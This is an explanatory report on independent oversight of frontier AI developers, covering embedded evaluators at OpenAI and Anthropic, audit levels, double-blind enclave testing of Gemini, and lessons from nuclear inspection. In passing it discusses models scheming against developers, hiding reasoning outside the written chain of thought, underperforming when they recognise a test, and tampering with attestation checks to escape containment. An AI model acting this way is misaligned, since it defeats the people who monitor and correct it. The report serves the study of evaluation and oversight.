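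This is a large improvement on the summer pilot. A company that redacts an embarrassing passage now risks METR stating that the redaction was unjustified, which might attract more attention than the passage would have. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR also promised to describe the limits of its access in its report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

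On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge from September. He approves of the organisations OpenAI chose but doesn't think the terms meet that pledge.

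Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six people from Apollo are to work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models used inside the company have not attempted it, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

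Apollo needs corroboration to publish what it learns in conversation. If an engineer mentions over lunch that his team switched off a monitoring system for two days during a training run, Apollo must find independent proof, such as a log, or get OpenAI's formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the findings. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over what Apollo can report about events that left no record.

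METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's October proposal. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Transluce, a research lab, examines how OpenAI tests its models' behaviour after training. Goodfire, which studies the calculations inside models, helps monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

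Critics objected most to the restrictions on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Korbak said that Altman had overpromised in September and that OpenAI was quietly abandoning the promise. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

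| Arrangement | People | Duration | Access | Exclusions | Control of publication | May evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | 3 | 6 days over three visits | About 1,300 transcripts, message board, nine researchers | Main model, safeguards, causes in training | OpenAI can redact anything non-public except general terms | Yes, in a summary statement |
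| METR and Redwood at OpenAI: monitoring pilot | 2 | 21 July to 11 August | Code, documentation, some technical staff | Changes to the system after 21 July | Broad summary only, after redaction | No |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | From October | Roughly that of internal risk assessors | Customer data, legally privileged material, architecture | No veto; redactions in set categories | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
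| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unspecified | One review | What Anthropic grants for one chapter of a report | Everything else | Anthropic must approve | Unspecified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, training data and records, approved staff | What OpenAI withholds for security, feasibility or trade secrecy | OpenAI may request redactions | Yes, with their effect on the conclusions |
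| METR at OpenAI | Unspecified | First phase | Models and records from one training run | Other runs | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Yes, if major |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unspecified | First phase | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Whatever OpenAI has not approved | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Yes, if major |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unspecified | First phase | Internal workings of models during training | Unspecified | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Yes, if major |

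The last three answers in the final column follow OpenAI's description of its standard practice, so individual contracts may differ.

### Why architecture is the hardest exclusion

Anthropic lets METR see a lot about how it trains its models but normally withholds the architecture. According to Clubic, the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. The fear is reasonable, but the architecture can determine whether overseers can trust the chain of thought.

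A Transformer runs a fixed number of layers of calculation for each token it writes. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does in long division, and an overseer can read them too. Other designs let a model pass its internal numbers from one round of calculation to the next without turning them into words. In 2024, researchers at Meta showed that a small language model could solve some logic problems this way.

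A model with such a design might still write out its reasoning, but the decisive part could happen where nobody can read it. Korbak and Balesni, two of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, led a 2025 paper with several dozen co-authors that warned about this and urged developers to consider it when they choose an architecture. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in a million lines of reasoning needs to know whether the model could have planned something without writing it down.

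Anthropic says it generally tries to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The company therefore decides when the stakes are high enough, and an evaluator who doesn't know that the design has changed won't know to ask. A narrower disclosure might be enough, and it wouldn't tell anyone how to build the model. METR could ask how many steps of calculation the model can perform before it has to write a token, and whether that number has grown since the previous model.

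Even so, the number could help a rival. If METR reported that a leading model no longer needed to write out its reasoning, other developers would learn that such designs work at full scale without spending more money to find out. METR might have to keep the number to itself and publish only its opinion of how far overseers can rely on the written reasoning, though a sudden change in that opinion would still give rivals a hint.

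Evaluators with no access to a model's design can still measure how hard a problem it can solve when it must answer without writing anything first. If a new model solves problems this way that its predecessors could solve only by writing out their reasoning, its chain of thought has become a less reliable guide to its reasoning. However, a model that recognises the test might perform below its ability.

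OpenAI lists source code, which could reveal the architecture, among the resources assessors may receive, but each assessor gets only what its evaluation needs. Apollo's fourth claim, about detectable reasoning, is hard to assess without at least some of that information. The EU's AI Office can demand the architecture from both companies, though Anthropic normally withholds it from METR's team in Anthropic's own office.

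### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. A bank knows more about its risks than anyone outside it, so regulators put examiners inside to notice problems before they affect the public.

The similarity is daily presence. Someone with a desk in the building hears that a project is late, notices that a test has disappeared from the schedule, and can ask why, whereas a visitor sees what the company has prepared. This matters for AI because developers change their models and safeguards often. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold.

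Unlike METR, American bank examiners have a statutory right to examine all of a bank's affairs. The bank can't choose its examiners or narrow their questions. If they find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop and fine it if it doesn't. METR works at Anthropic by invitation. It can recommend changes, but its only sanction is publication, so the dispute over redactions was really about whether the evaluators would have any power.

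METR has better terms on publication than American bank examiners do. Bank regulators treat examination reports as confidential, so a bank's customers normally don't learn what the examiners found, and the public has to trust the regulator to act. That trust can be misplaced. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. Its supervisors had strong powers and had seen many of its faults, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

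Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because a large bank gets whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. A closer equivalent would be a public agency with the level of access Anthropic grants, METR's right to publish and the power to stop a training run. The AI Office's new inspection powers come nearer to this than any of the private arrangements, though the office has not yet used them to examine a leading model from the inside.

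### How much assurance each audit level gives

The four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 also differ in how much of the company they cover. At level 1, auditors can mainly describe a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 would require still less trust in the company, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception.

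The Hugging Face investigation fits level 1 best, because OpenAI chose the scope and supplied all the data, although the test with the 100 messages went beyond trusting the company. METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to level 2, since the team can look at practices throughout the company and staff can volunteer information. Apollo's access at OpenAI is deep but limited to four specific claims. Nobody is near level 4. An evaluator who reads logs on the developer's own computer usually cannot independently check that the logs are complete.

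Brundage and colleagues list several ways to move up the scale without exposing secrets. A developer could show the most sensitive material to only some members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could read information too sensitive for any outsider and report a summary. They also want an accreditation scheme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the authority to disqualify lax auditors. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the paper, so it partly reflects the evaluators' view of their own profession.

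### Independence, leaks and too few people

METR and Anthropic have roots in the same AI-safety community, and critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies because it works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computation. It says it otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their employees and controls its own research methods.

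METR's record offers some reassurance. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research, and publicly said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, it said that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the best terms of any evaluator, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But one case can't show how either side would behave if criticism threatened a product release. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, openly or not, that they give something up for their privileged access.

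Payment is a more serious problem for Accenture. Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase. Accenture has a separate partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. A harsh evaluation could therefore reduce Accenture's income from both arrangements. Anthropic believes governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

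A proposal in Tech Policy Press calls for developers to pay into a shared assessment fund, with the first contributions coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An evaluator's pay would then not depend on its verdict on any one company. But if the developers also decided who received the money, an evaluator who had offended all of them would still go unpaid. A levy that a public body collected and distributed would avoid this.

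The companies worry most that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Their precautions include escorts, company-owned computers and binding agreements. Anthropic's terms also bar other METR researchers from seeing the embedded team's work, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Such restrictions matter more now that METR has agreements with both companies. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods before anyone moves between auditing and industry, in either direction.

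These rules make the inspection less useful as well as less risky. An escort who hears every conversation will discourage employees from speaking frankly, which is why METR asked for private interviews. An evaluator allowed to work at only one developer can't tell whether a fault there is normal for the industry. The developers also accept a larger risk from their own staff than from evaluators. METR's team doesn't normally see the architecture, but an engineer who helped design it can leave for a rival, because California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

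The objection that there are too few evaluators is harder to answer. If the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack averaged two million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them. That average is plausible, since many ran to several million. The three people who examined them had six days and gave most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. They also had no time to use much of what some of the searches turned up.

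Krell regards the six evaluators at Anthropic as a pilot and would judge the company by whether it adds more as its models become more capable. OpenAI can reply that it has brought in four organisations with different specialities. More people won't be enough at either company, because its agents produce text much faster than people can read it. Evaluators will still depend on AI systems to search the records, and those systems may belong to the company being inspected. At OpenAI, the investigators searched the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had taken part in the attack.

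## Testing a secret model with secret questions in a secure enclave

The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic work on computers that the companies control. If a check only involves putting a fixed set of questions to a model, the two sides can instead use a machine that is meant to keep each side's secrets from the other. Google announced on 27 August 2026 that it had let outsiders test one of its models this way. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the project's technical report, describes a test in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions.

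Google had four partners. AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. Miles Brundage, who led the paper on audit levels, founded it after leaving OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). MLCommons is an industry consortium that writes standard tests, and Singapore's AI safety institute brought its own questions. OpenMined, another nonprofit, makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the work.

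### Why the evaluator has secrets too

Developers rarely give evaluators a copy of the weights, because they can't control what happens to a copy. Evaluators therefore usually send their questions to the developer's computers, which receive every question in readable form. If the questions get into the next model's training data, its score may overstate its ability. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of a 1,000-question test without having seen any of the questions. If 100 of the questions leak and it learns to answer all of those, it will score 64 per cent. Such leaks may be common. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of them in roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

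*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, by Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, describes the conflict using sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs to learn from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs to learn from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P_M and R_E overlap, and it is mutual if P_E and R_M overlap too. An owner doesn't strictly need to read the questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the obvious way to get that is to watch what the evaluator sends.

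The questions themselves may also be dangerous, for example if they concern weapons. And a developer that knows how a test works can prepare for it without improving anything else. Bucknall and his co-authors compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and polluted more when they were not being tested. An AI developer wouldn't need a way to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and still controls the system.

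Some developers promise to keep no record of an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator can't easily check. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set away from the company's computers.

One objection to secret questions is that outsiders cannot tell whether they are bad. MLCommons partly addresses this with its safety test, AILuminate. It says the test has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, and that it has published 1,200 of them as a demonstration. Readers can judge the style of the test from this sample, while the unpublished prompts stay useful. Accrediting evaluators would also help.

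Another objection is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators who shared their methods with them. Anthropic made this point after an early audit by the group that became METR. Bucknall and his co-authors reply that the developer could instead tell the evaluator more about the model. That would protect the evaluator's independence, but the developer would have to reveal more of its own secrets.

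### What the chip can prove

A secure enclave hides its contents from the owner of the machine it runs on. Its guarantees begin with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that show which public keys belong to genuine chips. The cloud company that owns the chip doesn't know the private key, so it can't forge the chip's signatures.

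When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Anyone who copies the memory while the enclave is running should get only scrambled data.

But encryption doesn't protect the data from the program inside the enclave, which could send the questions to Google, so the user has to know which program is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, takes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file, and changing a single character changes it completely. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints. This signed statement of what the enclave is running is called remote attestation.

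Before sending anything secret, a careful user makes three checks, which Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sets out:

1. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
2. The fingerprints match those of software that the user has approved.
3. The report contains a random number that the user has just supplied, so nobody can be replaying an old one.

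In the double-blind design, the report also contains a new public key from the enclave. The user encrypts the data with this key, so only that enclave can decrypt it.

A fingerprint is of little use unless the user knows which software produces it. Reproducible builds, which Huawei struggled to provide, solve this by letting anyone rebuild the program and compare fingerprints. If even one honest person gets a different fingerprint, that exposes a substitution. The chip's lowest-level software is closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that. But every customer gets the same software, so it is hard for a cloud company to alter it for one victim.

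Attestation does not show that a test was any good. Bicakci proposes using attestation when an AI system helps to score grant applications, but stresses that it shows only that the right model applied the right version of the rules to an unaltered application. A biased model can therefore pass all three checks.

### How two parties use one enclave

An enclave protects one customer from a cloud company, but an evaluation involves two customers who also distrust each other. In the classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. They could start an enclave running a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs whose is larger, and deletes everything. Each would read the program, check the attestation, and then enter a number.

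This is harder for an AI model because the programs are secret as well as the data. The developer's code for running the model reveals its architecture, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal how to cheat. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out the sensitive lines of its code. A neural network is a long series of basic operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, that public software libraries provide. If the enclave guarantees that the blacked-out lines use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out, the other party can accept the code without knowing how it combines the operations.

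The whole procedure goes like this:

1. One party rents the enclave and starts it. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
2. Both parties ask for the attestation and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each supplies a dummy of its secret, such as invented questions or a fake model, for the other to practise on.
4. The developer uploads its weights and code, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code, all through encrypted connections.
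5. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the parties have agreed should get it.
7. The enclave shuts down and its memory becomes unreadable.

### The Gemini test

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest in a family Google released in 2025. It ran on a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. GPUs are the chips that do most AI calculation. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed before. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute then ran its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

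According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. AVERI's staff could see both, and they judged the responses themselves. So more than a score came out of the enclave, although the paper's diagram of the method refers only to aggregate figures. The paper shows that such a test can work, but it doesn't report how Gemini did, so readers don't learn whether the model helps people build weapons.

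The pilot also fell short of its design in three ways. Google's code for running Gemini used components that aren't in public libraries, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted that it therefore couldn't inspect all of the code or rely on the approved list to limit what the hidden parts could do.

Outsiders also couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google does publish the system's source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated its build process.

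Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the company that owned the model, the cloud and the operating system also confirmed that the enclave was genuine. The manufacturers' keys are supposed to mean that an evaluator doesn't have to trust the company it is testing, but in this pilot AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. More accurately, Google couldn't see them without deliberately subverting its own system. This protection is still useful because many leaks probably happen by accident, when a computer logs the questions and somebody later trains on the logs. The enclave makes such accidents much less likely, but it gives weaker protection against a developer that is prepared to cheat.

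An enclave also doesn't stop a developer from choosing which results to publish. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. Suppose 27 equally good versions would each score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 due to chance. The highest score will typically be about 74. Each test could carry a valid attestation, so the public would also need a complete record of the tests.

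Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain advanced models during dangerous tests. If a model altered its own weights or the surrounding software, they suggest, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the fingerprints they describe record each layer as it loads, so a program can change later without changing the report. In their own example, an administrator logs in and changes the code after the report has gone out. Catching such changes would require repeated checks, and a model capable of escaping might interfere with those too.

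### Two earlier prototypes

OpenMined had tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which also used an H100, but in Microsoft's cloud. Neither side used real secrets. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer with a secret model would have wanted to hide.

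The useful finding was that reaching agreement took far longer than the computing. With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. The computers took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to move the files, do the calculation and return the result. Participants wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without making them read the certificates. Two years later, the Gemini team also found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

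*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) goes further by also verifying which model customers use after the test. An auditor loads a secret test and a developer loads a secret model into an enclave, which publishes the score together with fingerprints of the model and the test. The developer then serves the model to customers from another enclave, which starts only if the weights have the same fingerprint. Each customer gets signed evidence that the model answering is the one that earned the score, which would expose a swap like Meta's on the LMArena leaderboard. After an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use this evidence to show a court which model had been driving and how it had scored in its audit.

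The prototype was slow. Its enclaves ran in Amazon's cloud on ordinary processors without a GPU, so the team used a small public model, Llama 3.1, and rounded its weights to four bits each to save memory. The team gave the model 500 prompts from each of three tests.

| | Enclave, four processor cores | Four cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
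| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

If 500 answers average 200 tokens each, generating them takes about 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU. The GPU also ran the model without the rounding, which partly explains its higher accuracy.

Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure follows from the prices in the table, but the second compares the processor without an enclave to the GPU. The enclave itself costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

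Almost all of that overhead comes from the lack of a GPU, and newer enclaves include one. Estimates of the remaining overhead vary widely. Schnabl and colleagues think a finished system on such chips might cost as little as five times as much as ordinary use. The Gemini paper says computing slows by less than 5 per cent, but takes that figure from Nvidia's own engineers. Even the higher estimate would be affordable for a test of a few thousand questions, though not for serving every customer.

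Size is a bigger obstacle. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, so it would need at least 25 H100s to hold it. The enclave would then have to extend across many chips and the cables between them, and Trask and colleagues name that extension as their next step. Tests of agents that browse the web or work in groups would be harder still. An enclave protects secrets by blocking most messages to the outside, so everything the agents need would have to be inside it.

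### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

During 2025, several university teams showed that a person with physical access to the server can defeat the encryption. They placed a cheap circuit board between the processor and its memory, where it could record or alter the encrypted data as it passed. Some server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so repeated patterns reveal information. In the most serious cases, the researchers recovered keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can produce a valid report for an enclave that doesn't exist.

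The chip makers mostly replied that they had never designed these products to resist an attacker with physical access to the machine, and that customers should rely on the data centre's security. That answer is reasonable for a bank renting space from a cloud company with no interest in its data, but not for an evaluator whose questions are in a data centre owned by the company being tested. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees, but these attacks suggest that a cloud company might be able to do it alone.

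Users can refuse chips and software versions with known weaknesses. Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2025 memory attack as one reason their system allows this. But an update can't repair every weakness in the way a chip encrypts its memory, and users can reject a stolen key only once they know it was stolen.

It therefore matters who has custody of the machine. If the developer has it, the evaluator's questions are exposed and the developer might forge the report. Giving it to the evaluator exposes the weights, which are worth far more than the questions. A neutral data centre, with locks and cameras that both sides have approved, would reduce both dangers, but it would bring back some of the guards and escorts that the enclave was supposed to replace.

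Developers already accept some of this risk for money. According to NVIDIA, the same technology protects Gemini models running in buildings that customers control. Google Cloud says Apple uses enclaves on Google's machines to protect Apple users' data. Both companies are promoting their products, but this commercial use makes it harder for a developer to argue that enclaves are too immature for an inspection.

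Using enclaves from several manufacturers makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three kinds of enclave has a 5 per cent chance of being broken, independently of the others. If all three run the same test and the user accepts only a result on which they agree, an attacker has to break all three to forge it, which has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening. But the weights and questions are now in three places, so the chance that at least one enclave leaks them rises to about 14 per cent. Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust any manufacturer, but they are still far too slow for the largest models.

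### The five guarantees of structured transparency

The idea behind these tests predates the chips that ran them. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) ask how people can put information to an agreed use without allowing any other. A sniffer dog at an airport, for example, can show that a bag contains no explosives without revealing what else is in it. Their framework has five guarantees, which they illustrate with a letter.

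| Guarantee | What it means | In a letter | In the Gemini test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Whoever processes the information can't read it | The envelope | Encrypted memory, weakened by physical attacks and uninspected code |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work out more than the sender meant to reveal | Leaving private matters out | AVERI saw full answers, but customers can buy answers from the same model |
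| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The signature | A fingerprint of the weights could show that customers use the same model |
| Output verification | Nobody has tampered with the processing | The wax seal | Attestation, with Google's services signing and verifying it |
| Flow governance | The agreed rules can't change without consent | A safe that only the recipient can open | Both sides had to approve before the test ran |

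Protecting privacy can make information harder to verify. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), which applies the framework to AI, warns that hiding information can leave the recipient with no reason to trust it. The older paper traces this conflict to three problems. First, someone who shares information usually loses control of the copy. Second, proving one fact can mean revealing others. A driver's licence proves that a customer is old enough to buy a drink, but it also shows the barman the customer's address, and he won't accept a date of birth cut out of the card. Third, if a third party checks all the information and reports only the relevant fact, somebody has to oversee the third party.

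Enclaves are most useful for the bundle, because a program can examine everything and release only one line. They also remove the risk that a human auditor will gossip, since a chip takes the auditor's place. But the developer and the evaluator must still trust a third party, the chip's manufacturer. It is reassuring that chip makers don't care how a model scores on a safety test, but AI developers and cloud companies are among Nvidia's largest customers, and evaluators are not.

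### How much the answers give away

Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, which can leak information to a clever recipient. The number of possible results sets an upper limit on this output leakage. A score from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most log2(1,001), or just under 10, bits of information. A thousand scores carry at most about 10,000 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes, roughly the length of a 200-word note.

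A trillion weights of 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, about 1.6 billion times as much as a thousand scores. A thief who collected a thousand scores a day would need more than four million years to copy the model, even if the scores contained nothing but information about the weights. The scores would actually leak less, because an expert can usually guess a score to within a few points before seeing it.

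Written answers contain more information. A thousand answers of 300 words come to nearly 2 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the size of the weights, but a rival could train its own model on good answers without having the weights. For an unreleased model, the developer might insist that an automatic grader read the answers inside the enclave and release only the score. The evaluator could not then tell when the grader was wrong.

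The size of a leak is a poor guide to its value. The answer to "Does this model use method X?" is only one bit, but it may be the whole secret. Suppose a rival knows that the leader has made a breakthrough and has narrowed the explanation down to eight equally likely methods, each of which takes a month to try. Trying them one by one would take four and a half months on average, but the answers to three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right method immediately, because three bits can distinguish eight possibilities.

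The developer has to read the evaluator's scoring code before approving it, because a dishonest program could print a secret about the model in place of a score. The number of layers in a model, for example, is normally below 1,000, so it could pass for a score out of 1,000. A model with 96 layers would appear to have scored 9.6 per cent on chemistry, and nobody who looked only at the output would notice.

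Even a test run in good faith can reveal a secret. If one version of a model scores 12 on problems it must solve without written reasoning, and the next scores 70, an expert will suspect the developer has changed the architecture, though none of the questions were about architecture.

Some kinds of output directly reveal part of a model's design. For each token it writes, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Evaluators like to see these scores, or the probabilities derived from them, because they then need fewer repeated runs to get a reliable result. But suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens calculates each score as a weighted sum of the same 4,000 internal numbers. At most 4,000 of its lists of scores can then be independent, and any others are combinations of those. An evaluator who collects 5,000 complete lists and counts the independent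 ones learns the model's width, which is part of its architecture. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* suggests that contracts could address this risk, perhaps with software that recognises the pattern of such an attack.

Details of the test can leak information, as can its results. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells a similar service, notes that even the size of the weights or of the code that serves them can be highly sensitive. The Gemini paper, for example, says that the uncompressed weights went into a machine with one 80-gigabyte GPU. If they all had to fit in that GPU's memory and used 16 bits each, the model has fewer than 40 billion weights. That is a loose limit on a cheap model, so Google probably didn't mind revealing it. The team behind the 2024 pilot worries that with larger models, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal more.

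Rounding a detailed score to a pass or fail reduces the leakage from ten bits to one. But an evaluator who can repeat the test with a different pass mark each time can recover the score to one decimal place in ten runs, because each result halves the remaining range. The parties therefore have to limit the number of runs as well as the detail of each result.

Adding a little random noise to the score is another standard safeguard. Its best-known form, differential privacy, guarantees a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single record in a dataset, such as one patient in a medical study. It suits training data better than the developer's methods, because the architecture affects every answer the model gives, and noise small enough to leave the score useful may not hide it.

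A secure enclave doesn't help when a fact that matters for safety is also the one the developer wants to keep secret, such as whether a model can plan without writing its plan down. A program in the enclave could examine the architecture and reveal only a yes or no, but that answer may be what the developer wanted to hide.

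## How nuclear inspectors check plants and warheads without learning their design

Nuclear inspectors have long had to confirm facts about machines without learning their design. They inspect uranium enrichment plants without finding out how the centrifuges work. Physicists have designed a test that would show an object is a real warhead without revealing what is inside it.

### The trouble with enrichment plants

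Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Each machine raises it only slightly, so operators connect many of them into a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects and runs them.

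The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't make any. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) lists the agency's goals for enrichment plants. Inspectors should detect within a month the production and diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more). For natural or low-enriched uranium, the goal is to detect 75 kilograms of uranium-235 within a year.

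A small part of a large plant could produce 25 kilograms in a month. A report from PPPL, a physics laboratory in Princeton, describes a reference plant with eight units of ten cascades each. By the industry's standard formula, two of those 80 cascades would be enough. Inspectors who only weighed the containers entering and leaving the plant might miss this, so they needed to see the cascade hall.

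Operators of centrifuge plants had good reasons to keep inspectors out. Centrifuge designs were commercially valuable, and a country that learned one could build its own plant and enrich uranium for weapons. The IAEA recruits inspectors from many countries, so careless inspection might have spread the technology it was supposed to control.

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) describes how, for more than a decade, disputes over matters such as access to sensitive areas delayed a standard approach to inspecting centrifuge plants. In November 1980 the six countries that had centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) began the project with inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared a centrifuge programme, so a concession by one could expose the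 secrets of all three. By late 1981, Walker writes, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would agree terms for the plant at Almelo without them.

### Unannounced visits to the cascade hall

After two and a half years, the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" (Menzel, 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). A confidential document for each plant sets out the details, but the usual terms are well known.

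| Question | Usual terms |
|---|---|
| Who may enter the hall? | IAEA inspectors, and Euratom's at European plants, with an escort from the plant. The country can reject individual inspectors |
| How often? | About 4 to 12 times a year for a plant of moderate size |
| At what notice? | None before the inspectors arrive. The operator then has two hours to let them in |
| Along which route? | One that the operator and inspectors have agreed in advance |
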